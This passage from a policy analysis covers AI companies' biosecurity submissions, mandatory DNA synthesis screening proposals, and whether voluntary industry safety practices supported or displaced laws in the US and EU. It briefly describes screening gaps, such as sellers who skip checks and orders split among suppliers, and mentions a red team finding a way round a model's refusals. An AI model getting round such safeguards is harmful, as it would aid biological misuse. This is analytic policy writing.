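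The Forum also wanted studies of whether models could help someone hide a weapons project. The AI Safety Fund had invited proposals on this subject a month earlier. But the Forum did not publish its own brief on models and biological tools until almost twenty months after its comment.

The most concrete requests are in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), submitted in March 2025 after the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The Forum argued that the government has unique expertise and intelligence on CBRN weapons. A company can find out whether its model answers a question about a pathogen correctly, but it may not know whether the answer would solve a problem that has held back a weapons programme, because the evidence may be classified. The Forum therefore asked the government to support testing facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, and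 voluntary programmes in which government experts evaluate models before and after release. It also wanted the United States to lead on international standards and to work closely with foreign testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. It added that more testing capacity would help officials understand how others could use foreign models.

*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the written evidence for the House hearing of 4 June, hardly mentions biology. Meserole refers to CBRN threats only in a footnote, to point out that the Forum's confidential channel covers them. He asked for legal clarity about sharing information while discussing cyberattacks, though that clarity would help with biological warnings too.

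| Submission | Binding rules | Public capacity | Standards and guidance | Legal protection for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, misuse risk | No request | No specific request | Clearer advice on marginal risk, experts and disclosure | No request |
| December 2024, chemical and biological models | No request | Research and new evaluation methods | Norms for reporting biological tests | No request |
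| March 2025, AI Action Plan | No request | Testing facilities, research and voluntary government evaluations | International standards, and risk management methods from NIST | No request |
| June 2026, testimony | No request | Investment in cybersecurity tests | Standards for AI agents and frontier AI frameworks | Guidance on antitrust, export controls and public disclosure |

The Forum did not ask for binding rules for anyone in these documents. Its policy against lobbying explains why it stays away from bills, but it could still have told an agency that voluntary testing was not enough. The industry did ask officials to build their own laboratories for testing its products, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to keep them uninformed. With those laboratories, the government could check companies' claims about biology, provided the companies handed over their models.

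### The letter of June 2026

Two Washington think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised the letter and released it late on the evening of 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists all the signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also signed, though Zuckerberg did not. Nobody signed as an Amazon employee, so Amazon is the only Forum member without a senior executive on the list. Amazon may have objected to the text, or the organisers may never have asked it to sign.

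Most of the signatories work outside the AI companies. They include the chief executives of the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, former national security officials from both parties, and David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed. The AI executives joined a broad coalition whose cause predated their companies' interest in it.

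The signatories asked Congress to require four things:

- Sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA would check each order for "sequences of concern", which are stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
- They would verify that the customer is legitimate before shipping anything.
- They would keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check.
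- Makers of the machines that synthesise DNA would have to screen as well.

The companies asked Congress to act "this session" and praised the bills already under way without naming any. They also suggested that states consider setting their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines so that the laws would not conflict.

They pointed out that AI models now outperform virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, as SecureBio's virology test had shown, but called the evidence on present-day risk "genuinely mixed". That description is fair, since the models had given novices little help in the Forum's laboratory trial. They worried that models were improving quickly and might in time remove the knowledge barriers that have kept most people from making biological weapons.

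An obvious criticism is that the heads of AI companies asked for rules on businesses that sell DNA but not on businesses that sell models. The signatories answer that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". A seller's check can stop a dangerous order whether the customer got the design from a Forum member's model, a downloaded one or a scientific paper. This is a good argument for screening, and it helps that some of the DNA companies that would have to follow the rules signed the letter, but it doesn't address the lack of a request for rules on companies that sell models.

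### How screening works and why some sellers skip it

A laboratory can order DNA by sending the sequence to a company that makes the molecule and ships it back. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) recommends that these companies check both the order and the customer. Both checks are necessary because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, but someone with no connection to research probably doesn't.

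Benchtop synthesisers, which are small machines that make DNA inside the laboratory, complicate screening because no seller sees what the buyer makes with them. The machine's software has to screen each job before it starts.

Gene synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. In 2009 several manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on voluntary safeguards. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a White House policy from April 2024 that required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy from sellers that screened. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise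 or replace that policy.

Voluntary screening leaves gaps because an attacker needs only one careless seller. In recent tests, several American companies were willing to ship fragments of tightly regulated viruses to home addresses without asking questions, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports mandatory screening. If eight of ten sellers screened perfectly and two didn't screen at all, an attacker who picked one at random would have a 20% chance of getting the order filled, but one who knew which two didn't screen would succeed every time.

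The funder Sentinel Bio has set a goal that more than 80% of sellers will screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). Sentinel Bio also wants policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which sellers might let an order through.

Competition discourages sellers from screening. If the checks add $5 to the cost of a $100 order, a company that skips them can charge $5 less and deliver sooner. Companies that screen would like the law to remove that advantage, and ARI notes that leading firms and the consortium have long asked for this. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says many leading American firms already meet the standards in the main Senate bill.

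### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced that bill on 29 January 2026, four months before the letter. They presented it as a way to protect American leadership in biotechnology as well as national security (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026).

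The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding rules. The rules would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, including foreign companies, as well as makers and resellers of the machines that synthesize them. Sellers would have to screen orders against an official list of sequences of concern and verify their customers' identity and legitimacy.

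Some dangerous orders are hard to recognise because the buyer has split them among several companies, so none of them sees the whole order. The bill would set up a way for sellers to report suspicious orders to a central body that could detect such cases, with protections for customers' privacy. No company can solve this problem alone, however carefully it screens, which is a strong reason for a law.

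Auditors would check the sellers' work and send them test orders at random intervals. A company that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

The bill as introduced does not expressly require sellers to keep records of their orders, although the June letter has record-keeping in its title. Auditors could hardly do their job without records, so the Commerce Department might add the requirement in its rules. The signatories evidently wanted Congress to put the requirement in the law itself.

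The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, an earlier proposal, would also make screening mandatory, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), a much milder bill, would support NIST's work on screening standards. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes the bill's aim as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation", through voluntary standards. House leaders scheduled it for the floor in the week of 20 July. The bill would probably make screening more accurate, but sellers could still choose not to screen.

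### What it would cost, and which sequences count

How much staff time screening takes depends heavily on how the government defines a dangerous sequence. Suppose a seller receives 10,000 orders a month, almost all of them harmless, and its software wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff then have about 100 false alarms to investigate, which takes 100 hours at an hour each. If the government widens the definition and the software flags 5%, the work grows to 500 hours and many more scientists wait for their materials. If the government narrows it and the software flags only 0.1%, the work falls to ten hours, but the software may miss something dangerous.

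Lists also go out of date. Screening against a list catches sequences that resemble something on it, but a biological tool may design a sequence that behaves like a known hazard without resembling it. The Senate bill tries to address this by allowing quick provisional additions to the list and requiring the Commerce Department to update its rules at least every two years. It would also have NIST develop models that predict what a sequence does, so that screening would depend less on resemblance. This research is necessary, but nobody knows yet how well these predictions will work.

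To limit the burden, the bill would let sellers offer faster checks to universities and other institutions with a good record, and would exempt plainly harmless products from customer screening. The government would help sellers with ambiguous orders on request. These measures should help most customers, but a new company or an independent researcher without an institution's reputation would probably still wait longer.

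Large manufacturers that already screen would pay little extra under a mandate, whereas a small competitor might have to build a system from scratch. The Commerce Department would also consult industry experts when it drew up the list. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, as a risk of screening policy. Hopkins still wants enforceable US requirements and thinks they could spread abroad because foreign sellers want American customers.

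### The November 2026 policy and the bill's prospects

On 5 November 2026, before Congress acted, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter policy, fifteen months after the deadline in the executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, who must use screening software that NIST has tested. The policy comes into full force in October 2027.

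| | What the June letter's signatories wanted | Senate bill, as introduced | White House policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All sellers and machine makers | All who sell to people in the United States | Federally funded buyers and the suppliers they use |
| Orders | Check for sequences of concern | Check against an official list, and detect divided orders | Check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) |
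| Customers | Verify before shipping | Verify, with faster checks for trusted institutions | Verify |
| Machines | Screen requests | Same duties as DNA sellers | Refuse jobs that a tested screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Records | Keep orders and sequences | No express duty | Keep for at least eight years |
| Penalties | Not specified | Damages of up to $750,000 | Loss of funding, and up to five years' exclusion |

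The policy is stronger than the bill in some respects, particularly on records and machines. But it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Buyers with federal money have to know which suppliers have certificates, which could help others find the suppliers that don't and undermine Sentinel Bio's goal of keeping attackers uncertain. A later administration could also withdraw the policy without Congress's approval.

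*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, gives specialists' reactions to the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford, who had signed the June letter, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who also signed it, thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some key terms vague. He expected it to create a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers and worried that buyers could still divide orders among suppliers.

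Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins had broader doubts. The policy applies only in the United States and only to new machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace the many machines already in laboratories. People can also alter DNA without ordering it from anyone. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a pandemic whatever its origin.

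Congress has moved slowly. In April, the American Institute of Physics' tracker page *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* showed one co-sponsor for the Senate bill and no action since its introduction. A bipartisan House bill on screening followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. The House bill came three months after the letter, but there is no public evidence that the letter prompted it. The White House policy did not originate with the letter, since the order behind the policy dates from May 2025.

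Neither bill had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them. NTI wants the combined bill to cover every supplier, including those that sell abroad, and to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. No further progress was public by early December. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

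## 2025 to 2026: whether voluntary practices strengthened public rules or replaced them

The heads of the AI companies asked Congress to make voluntary screening of DNA orders mandatory. The companies' own models remain subject mostly to practices the companies chose, and people disagree about whether those practices have helped governments write rules or given them a reason not to.

### What each claim predicts

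If voluntary practices strengthened public rules, laws would use definitions that the industry worked out, governments would use tests that it paid for, and companies would be legally required to do what they once promised. If the practices replaced public rules, politicians would cite them as a reason not to legislate, or pass laws that only require what companies already do. Here *pre-emption* means this second effect, rather than its more familiar meaning of a federal law overriding state laws.

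Both sets of predictions can be true of the same law. A law that requires every company to publish a safety policy makes a voluntary commitment mandatory, but it may also have replaced a law that would have set a minimum standard. Nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the Forum.

Similar wording in Forum briefs and legal texts is weak evidence that the Forum influenced the law, because company scientists, officials and academics read the same papers and often move between the same jobs. Better evidence would be a legal text that names the Forum, a drafter who credits it, or a distinctive idea in the law that first appeared in a Forum brief.

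### The economics of self-regulation

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a study of pollution by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, sets out a standard explanation of why an industry might write rules for itself. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, and the public has less to gain from it if companies have already cut some of their pollution voluntarily. People may then not campaign at all, so companies have a reason to cut just enough to avoid a law. The economists found that American firms cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which they took as a sign that regulation was a greater threat there.

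Suppose a safety law would cost an industry $100 million a year and has a 50% chance of passing. The industry's expected cost is $50 million. If spending $15 million on voluntary measures lowers the chance of a law to 20%, the expected cost, including that spending, falls to $35 million. The industry's expected costs are lower even if the measures prevent very little harm.

Even proof that the Forum had made a law less likely would not show whether it had harmed the public, because its voluntary measures could also prevent accidents. Suppose a law would prevent ten accidents a year and the voluntary measures would prevent four, but the measures cut the chance of a law from 50% to 20%. Without the measures, the public can expect five fewer accidents a year. With them, it can expect 5.2 fewer, given a 20% chance of preventing ten and an 80% chance of preventing four. If the measures prevented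 only three, the figure would be 4.4, and the public would be better off without them.

Voluntary rules also need some way to deal with members who ignore them, and the Forum's briefs have no sanctions. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, an environmental programme of the American chemical industry. They found that its members did not improve faster than other chemical firms, and blamed the lack of explicit sanctions.

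The theory fits the Forum only in part. It assumes that the industry acts to keep the government out, but the government had asked for something like the Forum. Five days before the Forum launched in July 2023, seven companies, including all four of its founders, gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments, one of which was to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards.

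### Biological risk in the EU's Code of Practice

Binding duties have gone furthest in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of their most advanced general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, and the Commission also uses the Code to judge companies that comply in other ways. Five of the Forum's six members signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

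The table compares the Forum's briefs with the Code and California's SB 53. The Code's wording comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) and from the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | Forum briefs, 2025 | EU Code, July 2025 | California's SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological danger | Significant help for people with little scientific training | Significantly lower barriers for attackers, or significantly greater impact | A contribution to serious harm to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage |
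| Who sets the threshold | Each company | Each company, but it must be measurable | Each company |
| What follows | More assessment or safeguards | No release unless the company finds the risk acceptable | The safeguards that the company describes in its own framework |
| Who sees detailed results | Trusted networks, if the company chooses | The EU's AI Office | The state gets summaries of risk assessments |
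| What the public sees | General findings, with hazards removed | A summary, without sensitive safety or commercial details | The framework and a report on each model |

The Code's definition of biological danger is wider than the common threshold the Forum identified in May 2025. The definition's first half, on lower barriers, is close to non-expert uplift. The second half covers models that help capable attackers do more damage, which the Forum did not discuss at length until July 2026. The Code also covers accidents. But it does not quantify "significantly" in either half, so companies still have to decide for themselves how much help is too much.

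Companies must define risk tiers by what a model can do, though they may add estimates of harm, as Google has. At least one tier must be higher than anything the model has reached, so that a company doesn't run out of thresholds once its model has passed the novice level. A company must also leave a safety margin for uncertain tests and for safeguards that might fail. If it can't show that the risk is acceptable, it must restrict the model or keep it off the market until it can. Under the Forum's briefs, when a model crosses a threshold, the company chooses whether to do more assessment or add safeguards.

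The reporting rules differ most. In the earlier hypothetical, a company's model scored 70% on private biology questions and its red team found a way round the refusals. Under the Forum's tiers, the public might learn only an overall level of risk, and the company would decide which experts saw more. Under the Code, the AI Office would receive the score, the comparison with human experts, an account of how testers had enhanced the model, and at least five randomly chosen questions and answers from each relevant test. The random choice matters because the Forum's single published example could be unrepresentative. The company could withhold material from the AI Office only where a national security law required it to.

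The public would see little more under the Code than under the Forum's scheme. Companies must publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove commercial secrets as well as hazardous information. Officials can therefore check what a company has withheld, which partly meets the objection that nobody independent can do so, but outside scientists still cannot.

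The Code also requires independent testing before release, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has looked for a qualified tester and found none. It gives 20 working days as an example of an appropriate length for most evaluations. SecureBio had about 15 for GPT-6.2 Astra and roughly a week for GPT-5.5, though OpenAI's other testing may have lasted longer. Testers must not depend financially on the company, which raises a question about those with grants from the AI Safety Fund, because several companies paid into it and the Forum now manages it.

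### Influence or resemblance?

The safety chapter does not mention the Forum. The independent experts the Commission appointed to draft it started work around October 2024, about nine months before publication, and the Forum's first biology brief came out that December. The drafters credit several rounds of comments from AI companies, civil society and independent experts, so companies are on record as contributing to the text, but they did so individually and alongside many others.

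The Code gives filtering training data, monitoring requests and answers, training models to refuse, and releasing models in stages as examples of safeguards. All four are also in the Frontier Model Forum's catalogue of 21 measures, and they are some of the closest matches between the Code and the Forum's briefs. But the catalogue came out 20 days after the Code, so the Code can't have taken them from the briefs. Both documents probably drew on what companies already did.

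The same is probably true of capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks with such thresholds by the end of 2023, well before the Forum compared its members' thresholds. In November 2025, METR combined the Code, California's law and the common elements of company policies into a template for companies, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). The three were evidently similar enough to combine, but the template does not show which of them shaped the others. METR did not recommend the template as sufficient for safety.

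The Forum may have more influence on how companies apply the Code than it had on the drafting. The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Forum exists largely to identify such practices, so a future brief could help establish what the term means, which would give a voluntary paper some legal weight. The drafters limited this effect by requiring the "state of the art" in many places. They define that as going beyond best practice, so a company could not defend an outdated biology test merely by showing that its rivals used the same one.

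There is better evidence that governments use tests that grew out of industry funding. SecureBio, whose virology test the AI Safety Fund supported, is developing biological evaluations for the EU's AI Office. SecureBio describes this as its second major government contract, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The companies' money helped build an organisation that two governments now hire, which is probably the clearest case in biology of voluntary work strengthening public oversight. The governments might still have obtained evaluations without that money, since SecureBio had other funders and they could have hired someone else.

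### How much discretion the EU leaves

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, examined how these duties work for biology. It found that companies keep "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risk, document it and report it to the AI Office. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats, so officials can't easily compare their results. The evaluations mostly cover the ordinary public version of a model. Officials also have limited insight into how companies respond to worrying findings, before or after release.

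The experts made nine recommendations and gave priority to five:

- Companies should evaluate the versions they offer through "trusted access" programmes.
- They should set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release.
- They should report how well their safeguards work and how well these resist attack.
- Each capability threshold should lead to a named response.
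- Companies should report biological uplift in a standard format.

The first recommendation fills a gap that matters more as safeguards get stricter. A company that blocks most virology questions for the public may offer verified scientists a less restricted version, as the Forum suggested for agents in July 2026. Tests of the public version show very little about what a dishonest scientist, or someone using a stolen account, could get from the less restricted one.

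A standard format for reporting uplift would address the baseline problem, which the Forum left open in May 2025. If two companies tested equally helpful models, one against the tools of 2021 and the other against today's internet, their figures would differ widely, and an official would have trouble telling that the models were alike. A regulator could avoid this by choosing one baseline for all companies.

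GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they should strengthen as models improve. The AI Act can require adequate safeguards, but officials who want to enforce that requirement will have to define "adequate", and nobody in the industry has yet offered a definition they could use.

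GovAI belongs to the consortium that the AI Office hired to work on these risks, so it could benefit if the Office wanted more evaluation. Even so, its findings are consistent with what others have found in the companies' published reports. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code, while companies could adopt the rest now.

The law may also not cover some powerful biological tools, because it is unclear whether they count as general-purpose models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine this question for ESM3, a model trained on proteins, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, and think it would be desirable for the law's duties to apply. The Forum's membership rules exclude firms that make only such tools, so those firms may be subject to neither the public rules nor the industry's voluntary ones.

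### California and New York

California passed the first American law on the safety of frontier models, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. It includes protections for whistleblowers and a way to report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

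The central duty in California's 2025 frontier model disclosure law closely follows what the Forum's members were already doing. Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It must update the framework at least once a year. The catastrophes the law covers include an attack in which a model gave expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. MultiState (2025) puts the cut-off for a large developer at $500 million in revenue and calls the act "largely a transparency law".

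The act also sets a baseline by excluding information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This resembles the "marginal risk" approach that the Forum urged on the US standards agency in 2024. Like Google's baseline, the act's baseline leaves out what rival models can do. Again, the idea was common among specialists, and there is no sign that legislators took it from the Forum.

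SB 53's approach to thresholds is good evidence for the claim that the law merely requires existing practice. A company that already had a framework could meet much of the act by checking that the framework covered the required topics. The act sets no minimum level of safety for biological risk, so a company with a lax threshold can comply by describing it accurately.

Until 2026, a member could have withdrawn its framework and lost, at most, its place in the Forum. California law now requires it to keep a framework and put it into practice. The law also covers large developers that never joined the Forum, such as xAI. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, information that Californian officials do not get through the Forum's confidential channel.

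Like the EU's Code, the act refers to practices the industry accepts. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, a framework must describe how the company approaches "industry-consensus best practices", along with national and international standards. The Forum's briefs are among the few written statements of such a consensus on biology. A company could cite them to show that it follows good practice, although the act only requires it to describe its approach. The briefs could therefore raise expectations if they are cautious, but companies could also use vague briefs to satisfy the law.

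New York's legislature went further in 2025 with the RAISE Act. As passed, the bill required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). ARI preferred this approach because it would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them. A company that promised very little biological testing and did exactly what it promised might satisfy California's act, but a court could still find its safeguards unreasonable under New York's bill.

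New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators that brought it much closer to California's law. The final version relies mainly on published safety plans and prompt incident reports. Both states therefore started with stricter bills and ended with laws based mainly on disclosure. This fits the theory that voluntary practices pre-empt regulation, because it is easier to argue that a mandate is unnecessary when every leading company already has a safety policy. But ordinary lobbying could also explain it, as could a governor's fear of driving a valuable industry away. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in their own names, which the Forum's policy against lobbying does not prevent.

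ARI's proposal for a federal law shows that the two claims are compatible. Under the proposal, agencies would set and enforce formal standards, which could identify best practices "emerging from industry commitments". ARI criticizes weak disclosure laws, but it expects the industry's voluntary work to supply some of the content of stronger laws.

### Washington's voluntary approach

The best evidence that voluntary practices took the place of public rules comes from federal policy. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. The first four are members of the Forum. Amazon and Microsoft, also members, did not sign. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing,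 including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of safety failures.

That day, House Speaker Mike Johnson resisted calls for regulation and did not commit to any legislation. He pointed instead to an industry "statement of principles" that described strong internal controls and layers of review, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). When asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

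Johnson, a senior legislator, offered the industry's new voluntary pledge where others wanted a law, which is very close to what the pre-emption claim predicts. He was not citing the Forum's work on biology, but the pledge describes practices that the Forum spent three years promoting, such as internal controls and outside review. The pledge would have been less believable if the industry had none of these practices.

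The accord leaves some room for law by referring to future "laws or regulations", though Basu called the reference vague. Its supporters already disagree about what the accord means. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. If Amodei's reading prevails, the accord could become an early draft of public rules.

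The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent for a stronger bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, and the Senate did not take up the bill.

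None of the reasons Cruz gave involved voluntary practices. Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, wanted to deal with conflicting state laws, and warned against legislating in haste. Cruz was also working with senators from both parties on a separate bill on catastrophic risk. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Ideology, party politics and disputes over state law can explain much of this delay without any influence from the Forum.

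Company leaders were by then asking for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their increasingly urgent warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning their own standards body only after a White House draft on federal oversight failed to win support. In that case the lack of public rules led to self-regulation, the reverse of what the pre-emption claim describes. A sceptic could answer that companies risk little by calling for a law that nobody expects to pass, and that their requests would be better evidence if they had named the duties they would accept on biology.

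By December 2026 Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The first two would go far beyond anything in the Forum's briefs, so some legislators evidently don't think voluntary practices are enough.

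### A testing framework that nobody can read

In June 2026, an executive order from the administration called for a formally voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models for testing up to 30 days before release. The Forum had asked for voluntary government testing in March 2025, so the administration may have adopted an industry request.

Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't compare any biological threshold it may contain with the Forum's. In October, two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information.

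In practice the government has also used compulsion. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing. These interventions don't fit well with the claim that voluntary practices strengthened public rules or with the claim that they replaced them. The government did not feel bound to rely on the companies' voluntary practices, but it acted case by case and not under a public rule that companies could read in advance.

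Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that calls were increasing for the government to set standards and review models in place of today's voluntary consultations. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants people to know that the government reviews the most powerful models for serious national security risks. A secret framework might improve the testing, but it can't assure the public that such reviews take place.

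### Should fixed triggers replace company judgement?

Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, criticizes voluntary rules more specifically. In 2023, his team learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had agreed in advance to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency, and the data showed no such spread.

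A trigger of this kind stops officials from ignoring a real emergency and from overreacting to a false one. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that AI and biology have no equivalent, since the White House accord lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act. Panjabi proposes three triggers:

| Sign of danger | Measure that Panjabi pairs with it |
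|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert | Independent red teaming before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design software |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening at DNA sellers, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop machines |

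The first and third signs are close to the Forum's non-expert uplift, but they differ in who acts. When Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that their models had crossed a biological threshold, each added safeguards to its own product. No government was obliged to act, DNA sellers did not have to tighten their checks, and rival developers could carry on as before. Panjabi writes that a line was crossed this year and "nothing followed". This is accurate about public policy, though it unfairly overlooks the companies' own safeguards.

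The proposal also has weaknesses. Independent red teaming and tracing tools mostly detect the danger, so they would have to be in place before the trigger. Only the third pairing reads like a response, and even there it would be odd to wait, since screening takes years to set up. The triggers are also hard to measure. Whether bird flu is spreading steadily between people has a yes-or-no answer, but the Forum's own laboratory trial could not distinguish a modest benefit from none.

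GovAI recommends a more modest version of the same idea, in which each threshold leads to a named response. A company could adopt this immediately. It would then be harder for the company to change its planned response after seeing a result, and officials could check whether it had done what it said.

Other critics think the companies' measures cover too little of the problem, however well they work. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose models in one part of a much larger plan. The report, from a Harvard group led by former White House homeland security adviser Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, refers to "critical gaps" in how such models' biological risks are handled. It also has chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused them, responding, and recovering. The Forum can contribute very little to most of that, so a government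 that treated its briefs as a biosecurity policy would omit most of what is needed.

### The case for letting industry go first

Defenders of voluntary practices can point to how quickly companies can revise them. The EU's Code took nine months to draft, on top of the years it took to pass the Act, and its drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years. Google reworded its biological threshold two months after the Code came out and added a new level seven months later. Anthropic rewrote both of its thresholds in 2026. A legislature would have struggled to keep up with these changes, and a law that specified the biology tests of 2024 would now require companies to run tests that every leading model passes.

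Companies can loosen their rules just as quickly. Google changed its wording before it found that Gemini 3 Pro was well short of the threshold, and Anthropic's new wording is narrower than its old wording in some respects. A binding rule would have made both companies justify the changes to someone else first. The Code does this to some extent by requiring companies to send the AI Office every new version of their framework, with a record of what changed and why.

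Expertise is a stronger argument, because the companies have the models, the specialists and the records of attempted misuse, and governments are short of all three. The Code's drafters urged the AI Office to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit as aggressively as the UK's AI Security Institute. Until governments have such staff, they can't write detailed rules on biological testing without relying on the industry or on organisations it funds.

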